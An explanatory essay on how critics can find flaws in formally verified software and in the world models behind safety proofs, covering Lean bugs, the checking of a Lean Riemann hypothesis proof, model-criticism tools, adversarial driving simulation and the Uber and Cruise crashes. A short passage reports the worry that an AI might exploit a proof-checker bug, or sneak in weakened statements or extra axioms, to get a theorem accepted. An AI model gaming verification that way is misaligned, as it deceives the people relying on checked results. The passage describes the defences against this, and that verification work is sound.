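One flaw was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed it. Nobody had proved any theorem about the archive reader. The main theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply to an archive that an attacker writes by hand.

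The other flaw was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It computed this sum as a 64-bit integer, which wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then let the program write far more than that. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The proofs couldn't have revealed it, because they assumed that the runtime was correct.

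The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it isn't due only to the proofs, because Lean's type system rules out many memory errors even in unverified programs. Fuzzing for crashes is also a poor way to find a specification that permits wrong answers, since a program can return the wrong file without crashing.

An earlier case had a similar pattern. CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, and its developers proved most of the translation correct. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. When two compilers turn the same program into versions that give different results, at least one compiler has a bug. According to kirancodes.me, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in the unverified front end. Both cases suggest that a critic with limited time should first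 check the parts that the proofs don't cover.

Even the program that checks the proofs can be wrong. An error in it might let someone prove a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and use that to prove that an unsafe system is safe. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding such errors during 2026. Bug reports rose sharply for a short time, both for Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of a proof, and for other proof checkers.

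Some people worried that an AI system with a hard theorem to prove would look for a bug in Lean's kernel instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded to the worry by encouraging more independent checkers, because they reasoned that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its correctness.

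### Checking the statement of a theorem

These precautions had a public test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Under the hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function other than the negative even numbers has a real part of 1/2. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, so people had to check that the statement it proved was actually the Riemann hypothesis.

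A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof, and dozens of people had compiled it. Most of the remaining work was checking the statement. In 17 million lines, an author could redefine a symbol so that a familiar formula meant something easier to prove. The communities therefore put the statement alone in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Experts in number theory and Lean had examined its wording.

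An author could also assume the conclusion by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared the release's 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official versions, which ruled out a hidden change to the definition of the zeta function. He ran these checks with Claude Code, so an AI system from the same family helped check Claude's work. That matters little here, because the results came from ordinary programs that anyone could rerun.

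The release also proved similar theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Their statements needed closer reading because they came with the proof rather than from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one condition at a time to see what it excluded. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. They would be false if they also covered a real part of exactly 0, because some of these functions have zeros there.

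This test is useful because a valid proof protects against only one kind of error in a theorem's statement. In a sound system, nobody can prove a statement that is too strong to be true, but it is possible to prove one that is weaker than intended. If an author had added a condition that limited the result to the first million zeros, every checker would have accepted the proof, and only someone who read the statement would have noticed.

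## How can a critic find a variable the model leaves out?

Suppose the warehouse floor is worse than in the earlier example, so that the vehicle crosses a wet patch on 2 per cent of its trips and 5 per cent of those trips end in a collision. The same calculation then gives an overall risk of about 1 in 900, which is eleven times the proved limit.

A critic who reads the world model line by line may find nothing wrong, because the friction value is correct for dry concrete. The critic has to notice that the model leaves out water. How hard this is depends on the vehicle's logs, which may record the water, record only its effects, or contain no sign of it.

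### Testing the model against data

A critic can find an omission by having the model generate data and comparing them with the real data. *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) describes the usual method, the posterior predictive check. An analyst fits the model to the real data, chooses a statistic, and uses the fitted model to simulate many datasets. If the statistic's value in the real data would be unusual among its values in the simulated datasets, the model describes that aspect of the data badly. A good match supports the model as an approximation but can't show that it is true.

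Whether a critic finds a missing variable depends heavily on which statistic it examines. If water doubles the stopping distance on 2 per cent of trips, the average over all trips rises by only 2 per cent, and an author could match that by slightly adjusting the friction value. The longest stops, or the difference between rainy and dry days, would show the effect of water much more clearly.

Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, leave this choice to a language model. It reads the model's code and a description of the data, including the column names, and writes test statistics as short Python functions. An ordinary program then computes a p-value for each statistic *T*:

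p ≈ (number of simulated datasets with *T*(simulated) ≥ *T*(real)) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of simulated datasets. If 3 of 1,000 simulated logs have a gap between rainy and dry days at least as large as the real log's, p is 0.003. The function serves as a witness because a judge can read and rerun it.

A critic that tries many statistics is likely to find a surprising one by luck. With 24 independent statistics and a threshold of 5 per cent, a perfect model would still draw at least one objection 71 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics. The correction can also remove good objections. The p-value of 0.003 for rain becomes 0.072, which is above the threshold, so the critic would drop that objection because it had also tried 23 other statistics.

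Li and colleagues tested the method on invented measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The radon level depended on the local uranium level and on whether the reading came from the basement or the first floor. The model under review used only uranium. The data also included two decoys, county and soil, which had no effect on the radon level.

CriticAL wrote 20 critiques, and five were significant at the 1 per cent level. In four of the five, it correctly pointed out that radon varied by floor. In the other, it correctly pointed out that the model got the range of radon values wrong, but didn't identify the cause. For comparison, a plain language-model critic was given the data and the model's predictions but ran no tests. Its advice was generic, and a second language model that revised the radon model in response often added every available variable,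 including the decoys. CriticAL's critique about the range led to similarly indiscriminate changes.

To measure error rates, Li and colleagues paired datasets with models that were either correct or deliberately damaged, such as a bell curve for data in which extreme values are much more common. The false positive rate, the share of correct models that were flagged, closely matched the chosen threshold, so a threshold of 5 per cent should give false alarms on roughly 5 per cent of correct models. At every false positive rate, CriticAL caught more of the damaged models than a fixed check of the mean and variance did.

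The critiques also helped on real data, where a language model used them to revise models written by experts and improved the predictions by more than two standard errors on 82 per cent of the datasets.

These are good results, but the radon test was fairly easy because "floor" was a column in the data. The critic had to notice that the model ignored a recorded variable, which is easier than thinking of an unrecorded one. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a log with a rain column that the author never used.

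Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) also point out, in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, that testing a model on the same data used to fit it can make the p-values unreliable. They propose running the check on data held back from the fitting. A critic of the warehouse model should likewise ask for logs that the model's author never saw.

### Criticism in an automated laboratory

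*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, which uses a version of CriticAL in automated cognitive science. Its AI agents write theories of human judgement as programs and test them in online experiments with paid participants. In each round, a critic agent writes eight statistics to expose weaknesses in the best current theory. Other agents see the significant results and propose new theories.

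One task was to say which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. The winning theory gave each participant a personal ideal for how often heads and tails should alternate. Even the most complex published theory that Auto-Psych started from had no parameters for individual differences. In all three tasks, Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than its starting theories did. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

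Auto-Psych compares each p-value with 0.05, without correcting for multiple tests. If the eight statistics were independent, a perfect theory would still draw at least one objection in 34 per cent of rounds. These false alarms matter little when a program can quickly check whether a revised theory predicts better, but they would matter more in the warehouse, where a safety engineer might spend a day on each one.

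### When the data show only the effects

If the warehouse logs don't record rain, wet trips will still show up as a few unusually long stopping distances. A critic can tell from these that the model is missing something, but not whether the cause is water, worn tyres or badly stacked pallets. Murphy (2026) explains in *Model Discovery Agent* that passive data usually can't identify the hidden variable, but experiments can. Here, someone could test whether water is the cause by wetting the floor and braking.

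Murphy's system automates this process. It keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by how well they fit the data, and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If even the best model predicts badly, a language model proposes new ones, which can include hidden variables.

In one test, the system studied simulated diabetes patients with 13 hidden variables each. It received only noisy glucose and insulin readings from six sessions per patient, and it chose the meals and insulin doses in four of those sessions. For one patient, it added hidden variables to its model for the lingering effect of insulin and the delay of the glucose sensor. Its forecasts were better than the rival methods' forecasts. Murphy scored the forecasts, not the hidden variables, because different mechanisms can produce the same predictions.

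Choosing experiments by disagreement can miss a variable that every model in the pool leaves out. If they all leave out water, they predict the same stopping distance on wet and dry floors, so their predictions give the system no reason to wet the floor. Prystawski and colleagues, who select experiments in a similar way, mention simulation studies in which randomly chosen experiments sometimes led to better estimates. Random choice can vary something that no model includes, but someone still has to put a wet floor on the list of possible experiments.

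### Suggesting variables from general knowledge

A language model may be able to state that water makes concrete slippery even if no log records water. In *IRIS*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a system could use such knowledge to identify a missing variable. They deleted one variable at a time from six causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and checked whether the system could name the deleted variable.

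IRIS first searches the web for documents about the remaining variables, and GPT-4o picks the most likely missing variable from each document. The system keeps a candidate if most of the relevant academic papers support a causal link between it and one of the remaining variables. It also keeps the five candidates with the highest pointwise mutual information, log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))], summed over the remaining variables. Pointwise mutual information is high when two terms appear in the same documents more often than chance would predict.

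| Causal graph | Plain prompt | Prompt with retrieved documents | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Respiratory disease | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Diabetes | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Obesity | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| Insurance | 22% | 41% | 59% |

Each percentage is the share of deleted variables that a method recovered. The smallest graphs have four variables, so recovering one adds 25 percentage points. The insurance graph is more informative because it has 27 variables, and IRIS missed 11 of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably recover more.

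The success rate measures recall. It doesn't count the wrong suggestions that came with the right one, and a judge would have to examine those too. The test also covers only variables that experts had already thought to include, which are probably easier to guess than those that experts overlook.

*MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026) shows how large the drawbacks of higher recall can be. It looks for missing arrows between known variables, not missing variables, but the same reasoning applies to both. The system tries to avoid omissions because a later reviewer can delete a false arrow, but nobody may ever examine one that was left out. Before it decides whether *X* directly causes *Y*, three AI personas suggest third variables that might explain the connection, such as a common cause of both.

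On a graph of 11 variables in cell signalling, the full system with GPT-5.4 found an average of 10 of the 19 true arrows and added 19 false ones. Without the preparatory step, it found only one or two true arrows and added two or three false ones. Another method based on a language model also found 10 true arrows but added about five false ones, so the extra errors were avoidable. The personas could also suggest variables missing from the data, but Nakada and colleagues didn't score those suggestions.

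Language models tend to predict too many causal links. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 openly available models whether one variable directly caused another. Recall was higher than precision for 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. On the largest graph, which had 186 variables, on average fewer than 1 in 50 predicted arrows were correct.

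In many of the errors, the variables were related but the model got the relationship wrong. The models classified 40 per cent of indirect links as direct causes and accepted 36 per cent of reversed links. Their stated confidence was 80 per cent or higher in more than four-fifths of these errors, so a judge can't use the critic's stated confidence to filter out bad suggestions.

A critic of the warehouse model might suggest humidity, tyre age, lighting and time of day along with water. The judge could test these against the logs or with a braking experiment, so a long list is tolerable if each test takes little effort.

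### Graphs that the model already knows

Researchers often use published causal graphs for these tests, and those graphs may be in a language model's training data. A language model that has memorized the graph only has to identify which variable name is missing.

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, tested whether language models could list a dataset's variables when given its name and the title of its paper. GPT-4o listed all 11 variables of the cell-signalling graph, one of the three graphs that Nakada and colleagues used. For each of five other graphs, it named zero to four variables. Batool and colleagues therefore based their main conclusions on those five.

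Kumar and colleagues ran a similar check on all 72 of their combinations and flagged five, all on one graph with seven variables. A model that can name a graph's variables can't necessarily reproduce its arrows. Phi-4, one of the flagged models, recalled six of the seven variables, but its attempt to reproduce the arrows still needed six corrections. A model that can't list the variables may also have been trained on text about the relationships between them.

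The IRIS results are also open to doubt because the system searches the web. Its cancer graph comes from a 2010 textbook, and a search could return pages that discuss the graph.

A critic that finds a missing variable because it learned from a textbook that wet concrete is slippery has still found a real flaw. But if it is already familiar with the textbook graphs it is tested on, its score may overstate the share of missing variables it would find in a new warehouse, where one could be a leaking pipe above aisle 14.

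### How strong would an unnamed variable have to be?

A critic who can't name the missing variable can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong an unknown factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues applied this reasoning to the suggestion that an unknown factor explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking itself was harmless, the unknown factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

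A modern version is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. Suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common in one group as in another, and multiplies the risk by *b*. It can then inflate the ratio between the groups' risks by at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). The E-value is the strength at which a factor with *a* = *b* could account for the whole of an observed risk ratio RR. Setting *E*²/(2*E* − 1) equal to RR and solving for *E* gives:

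E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

This holds for ratios above 1. For a smaller ratio, the analyst takes its reciprocal first.

Suppose vehicles without a new sensor have three times as many near misses per trip in the logs as vehicles with it. The author writes into the world model that the sensor causes the difference. The E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4, which means a hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 5.4 times as common on trips without the sensor and made near misses 5.4 times as likely. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other.

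The loading bay could be such a factor. Suppose the old vehicles make 80 per cent of their trips there and the new ones 10 per cent, and rain makes near misses 20 times as likely there as elsewhere. Even if the sensor did nothing, the old vehicles would have about 5.6 times as many near misses per trip, since (0.8 × 20 + 0.2) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) ≈ 5.6.

In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested whether four language models could calculate E-values from the details of four published medical studies, without being given the formula. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly, while DeepSeek made small errors.

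The models also suggested plausible hidden factors. For a study linking smoking to lung scarring, all four listed workplace exposure to substances such as dust, which the study hadn't measured. The E-value for having ever smoked was 3.7. ChatGPT and Claude rated a hidden factor as an unlikely explanation for the link, while DeepSeek and Gemini rated it as possible. DeepSeek gave the same answer for all 11 results, so its answers didn't help distinguish between them. Nobody checked whether the suggested factors were strong enough to matter, and four studies are too few to show how reliable such critics are.

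The same question applies to a proved limit. Suppose engineers slow the vehicle until the verifier proves a risk of 1 in 20,000, half of what the specification allows. An unmodelled condition that affects 2 per cent of trips would break the specification if it raised the risk on those trips above about 1 in 400, or 51 times the proved figure. The wet floor in this example is about 20 times worse than that, though a judge may doubt that any condition is so dangerous. The calculation shows how much protection the margin gives, but not whether a condition that bad exists.

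### Variables that never varied

All these methods can miss a variable that never changed in the data and that no critic thinks of. Prystawski and colleagues report that one of Auto-Psych's winning theories included a term for whether a picture was in colour or monochrome. Removing the term made no difference, because none of the pictures were monochrome. The experiments couldn't have shown whether colour mattered, so if the theory had left it out, no statistic would have revealed the omission.

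The warehouse has the same problem if its logs come from a dry summer. At 300 trips a day, a month of logs would cover 9,000 trips. If each trip independently had a 2 per cent chance of crossing a wet patch, about 180 would. But rain comes in spells, so a dry month's logs might include no wet trips. The simulated and real stopping distances would then match on every statistic. The E-value wouldn't help either, because it concerns hidden differences between the trips in the log, all of which were dry.

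Otherwise, the critic has to imagine what the model might leave out. Prystawski and colleagues warn that scientists who consider only the theories proposed by a single set of AI agents may overlook good ones that those agents find improbable. The same could happen in a safety review if the author and the critic are copies of one model, since a factor that didn't occur to one may not occur to the other. Hazard analysis, which safety engineers use to search systematically for what could go wrong, is partly a defence against this. Even a large set of test data can leave out the same factor, for example if it comes from a driving simulator that omits some of the ways real road users behave.

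A critic can partly guard against unknown variables by checking known ones that stand in for them, such as the date, the aisle and the vehicle's serial number. If stopping distances differ from month to month, something in the warehouse is changing, and the critic can notice this without having thought of rain. If every trip in the log took place between June and August, the critic can object that nobody has tested the model in winter.

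## What has adversarial testing in driving simulators shown?

A critic can simulate wet trips even if the warehouse logs contain none. Engineers have tested self-driving cars in simulation for years because dangerous situations are too rare on real roads to wait for. A driving simulator is a world model written as a program, which predicts how the car and everything around it will move. An adversary is a second program that controls the other road users, and sometimes the sensor errors, and searches for a run that ends in a crash.

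Most research on adversarial driving tests looks for faults in the driving system, but a critic of a safety proof mainly needs to find faults in the world model. A simulated crash is evidence of a fault in the driving system only if the simulator is accurate. Showing that the simulator is wrong requires other evidence, such as a manoeuvre that is safe in the simulator but makes the car hit a dummy on a test track. A simulated crash can still undermine a proof that uses a simpler model than the simulator. If the simulator includes puddles and the proof assumes dry concrete, a crash in a puddle is a good reason to doubt the proof.

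### The most probable failure

Random simulation is a slow way to find crashes. A vehicle that only just met the warehouse limit would need 10,000 simulated trips, on average, to produce one. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, searches instead for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the objective:

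maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each step, *a* is the adversary's action at that step, and *E* is the set of failures, such as every state in which the vehicle touches a person. Suppose two sequences in the warehouse end in a collision. In one, a worker steps out of an aisle just as the sensor cuts out, which happens on 1 trip in a million. In the other, two workers run out from opposite sides, which happens on 1 trip in 50 million. The search should return the sensor failure, and engineers would probably want to fix that first.

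Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the adversary chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. One version of the adversary used reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It lost 10,000 points if a run ended without a collision, plus a penalty for the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. It also lost log(1 + *M*) points at each step, where *M* is the distance between the adversary's action and the expected action, measured roughly in standard deviations. The adversary therefore scored highest by causing a collision with as little odd behaviour as possible.

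The adversary found collisions by exploiting a weakness that Koren and colleagues already knew about. Their simple driving program ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, so it could fail to react in time to a pedestrian who moved quickly from the kerb. The experiment shows that the search works, but it didn't reveal anything new about the car.

Such a search may not return the most probable crash. The formula above deducts about 2.3 points for one step with *M* = 9 and about 2.8 for four steps with *M* = 1, so the adversary scores higher by taking the single extreme action. But the four mild actions are far more probable under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues used for pedestrians. The bell curve is also a crude assumption, because it assumes that pedestrians hold their course on average, whatever the car does.

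What the adversary controls matters even more. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, mention road friction as something it could control. A search in the warehouse could find the wet floor quickly if the adversary controlled friction, but could not find it at all otherwise.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

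Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the adversary's moves. A gradient method calculates how a small change in another car's path would affect the outcome, then adjusts the path repeatedly to bring the cars closer together. This requires a simulator that allows the calculation, but reinforcement learning needs only the results of the runs. A generative method starts with a model trained to imitate recorded traffic and steers its output towards a collision. Many of these are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic scene or path step by step.

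In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars to attack only at moments that mattered for safety. They estimated that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. To avoid overstating the crash rate, the method gives less weight to crashes that the adversary made more likely. If dangerous lane changes are 1,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This correction depends on a traffic model's estimate of how common those lane changes really are. If that estimate is wrong, the crash rate will be wrong too.

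An adversary designed only to cause crashes tends to produce useless ones. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, point out that the adversary's cars may leave the road or move in ways no real car could. However, strict realism constraints can leave the adversary too weak to create dangerous situations.

Even a physically possible crash may be entirely the adversary's fault. Corso and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing often had a pedestrian walk into a car that had stopped or was driving properly. They redefined failure to count a collision only if the car had responded improperly for a large enough share of the run. They judged the car's responses using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for assigning blame. In most of the crashes the new search found, the car behaved improperly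 for more than a quarter of the run. In one of them, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked in front of it.

These rules are also a specification, so they can be wrong. As Corso and colleagues applied them, a car can behave improperly only once a collision is imminent. By this standard, a car that speeds past a row of parked vans does nothing wrong until someone steps out, and by then it may be doing all it can to avoid a collision.

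In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) limit the adversary to controlling one nearby car and, at each step, to the 20 moves out of 3,969 that a model of recorded traffic rates most likely. The adversary picks the move that brings the two cars closest together, unless another model predicts that the tested car could then no longer avoid a crash.

They measured two things. The collision rate is the share of scenarios that end in a crash when the tested car simply repeats its recorded path. The solution rate shows how often a planner (a program that chooses the car's path) copes with the scenario when it can react. These are the results on a dataset of traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving taxi company:

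| Method | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR, 20 likeliest moves | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR, 10 likeliest moves | 20.3% | 90.1% |
| SaFeR, 100 likeliest moves | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| SaFeR without the check for unavoidable crashes | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| ADV-BMT, a rival method | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The check for unavoidable crashes clearly helps, since removing it lowers the solution rate by 34 percentage points and raises the collision rate by less than seven points. With 100 moves to choose from, the adversary causes slightly more collisions, but its speeds look much less like those of real drivers.

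The collision rate describes a car that can't react, and the scenarios the planner failed to solve could be unavoidable crashes or the planner's mistakes, so neither column counts faults in a driving system. The planner also helped produce the data for the model that predicts unavoidable crashes, so it isn't an independent test of that model. Allowing only likely moves can also exclude a real danger, such as a driver who falls asleep.

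Another approach is to change where road users start rather than how they behave. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that the tested car never moves in 20 per cent of the Waymo recordings, and that 30 per cent begin with no other road user within ten metres. An adversary has few ways to create danger in such scenes. Their system generates a scene and adds one vehicle, choosing its starting point and destination. Ordinary driving programs then control all the vehicles.

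Averaged over 12 combinations of driving programs, the tested car came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64 per cent of these scenes, compared with 1.26 per cent of recorded ones. The rate of collisions that were its own fault rose from 0.15 to 0.97 per cent. Giving the car a destination raised the near-collision rate to 3.62 per cent before the system had learned anything about danger, but it also made the cars' starting speeds less realistic.

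Wu and colleagues' system caused less than half as many collisions as a rival method that placed vehicles close to the tested car (4.20 per cent against 9.07). But the tested car was at fault in almost a quarter of the collisions their system caused, compared with only about a tenth for the rival method.

Wu and colleagues also report that the adversary mostly learns the weaknesses of one driving program, and that these don't carry over to programs it hasn't encountered. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the search whenever they changed the driving software. This finding also means most of these crashes reveal more about a particular program than about the traffic model all the programs share.

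### Simulators that learn from recordings

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys how simulators represent other drivers. Popular simulators such as CARLA and SUMO typically use simple rules or replay recorded paths. A replayed driver can't respond to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Models that learn from traffic data can react, and the survey describes their rapid spread in both simulation and real vehicles.

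Some newer systems generate what the car's cameras would see. In *SAFEGEN* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), an AI model takes a video of an uneventful drive and picks a moment when a collision would be plausible. Image software then inserts a pedestrian close to the car, and a diffusion model fills in the frames between the safe beginning and the dangerous ending. Liu and colleagues made 850 such videos to test AI systems that answer questions about driving scenes. Training one of these systems on the videos improved its performance on real scenes by an average of 15.9 per cent. But the method doesn't estimate how probable the endings are, and the pedestrian in a finished video can't react if the car brakes.

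In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive worlds. It produces simulated camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) for events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. This could give an adversary many more scenarios to choose from. It also makes the simulator harder to criticise, because a trained black box has no written friction value to question, so a critic has to compare its output with real events.

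### Do simulated failures happen on a real road?

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) made that comparison with a real car running the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a detailed simulation of a test track in California and chose one situation, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The simulated car broke this rule in 2 per cent of 1,294 runs, which differed in when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they waited.

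Fremont and colleagues then ran seven of the cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Simulator's verdict | Closest distance in the simulator | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginally safe | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginally safe | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
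| Marginally safe | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The simulator was therefore a good guide to where failures might occur, but it was less reliable as a guarantee of safety. Of the 15 runs that the simulator predicted would be safe, 14 were, but with so few runs the true share of unsafe ones could be as high as about 32 per cent. The other was a near miss at 1.94 metres, where the simulator had predicted 5.85.

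That near miss is the most important result in the table for a critic of the world model, because a mistaken verdict of "safe" can put a dangerous car on the road. Testers who took only simulated crashes to the track would have missed it, and they have an incentive to do that because track time is scarce. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

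A mismatch may have causes other than a flaw in the simulator, such as the dummy starting late or a GPS error putting the car in slightly the wrong place. Fremont and colleagues therefore took the dummy's actual timing from four track recordings and re-simulated each run five times. In every case, the real path differed from the simulated ones by more than the simulated ones differed from each other, which random variation in the simulator can't easily explain. The worst-case gap averaged between 5 and 11, compared with 1 to 4 between simulations, on a scale that counts metres and seconds equally.

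One visible difference was that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the simulator may have modelled the effect of a slight uphill slope badly. That would be a specific objection to the world model, with the recording and the repeated simulations as evidence. Someone could test it by driving the same turn on level ground.

The size of the gap also limits what a proof in the simulator can guarantee about the real car. If the real car were always within one metre of its simulated position, and the pedestrian moved exactly as simulated, a proof that the simulated car stays at least 3.5 metres away would guarantee at least 2.5 metres on the road. With a gap of 5 to 11 metres, the extra margin would have to be longer than the car. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real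 car. They used a 2020 simulator with even older driving software, so newer ones may well do better.

### Comparing one simulator with another

Repeating a test in a second simulator is much easier than repeating it on a track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. Of 164 close encounters that ended safely in the first simulator, 100 weren't close encounters in the second, because the car and the pedestrian were further apart in space or time. Whether the car broke a safety rule also often differed between the simulators.

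Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used such disagreements as a filter. They tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Earlier studies had found that even repeating a test in the same simulator could change the result.

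When an adversary searched in a single simulator, on average only 47 per cent of the failures it found occurred in all three simulators. Sorokin and colleagues then had the adversary run every road in two simulators at once and favour roads where the car failed in both. The share rose to 70 per cent on average, slightly more than the 65 per cent from combining the results of two separate searches. But results varied widely. For the best pair of simulators, the share was 99 per cent with one lane-keeping system and 25 per cent with another.

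As with the paired translations of hardware specifications, a disagreement shows that at least one simulator is wrong about the case, while agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. Sorokin and colleagues didn't test any of the failures on a real road. Their filter keeps only the failures on which simulators agree, which makes sense for finding faults in a driving system, but someone looking for faults in a world model should keep the disagreements.

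### The Uber and Cruise accidents

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. KPBS (2019) reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

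The search in Koren and colleagues' experiments would probably have missed this failure. Their simulated pedestrians started at a crossing, and the adversary could distort the car's measurements of a pedestrian's position and speed but couldn't make the car misclassify a pedestrian as a vehicle. To find the failure, engineers would have had to add people who cross anywhere and the software that classifies objects to the simulation. The search would then have been easy, because the accident needed only one person walking across a road. But engineers who forget jaywalkers when they design the car may also forget them when they design the simulator.

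The car also had a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Police determined that the operator had been watching a television programme. A simulation of the car alone doesn't model the operator's attention, so it can't test this last safeguard.

The second accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the robotaxi couldn't have predicted the accident. It ran over her and stopped. By then she was out of view of its lidar, and the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. These findings come from the engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the accident as part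 of an investigation that Cruise commissioned (Koopman, 2024). Exponent also found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

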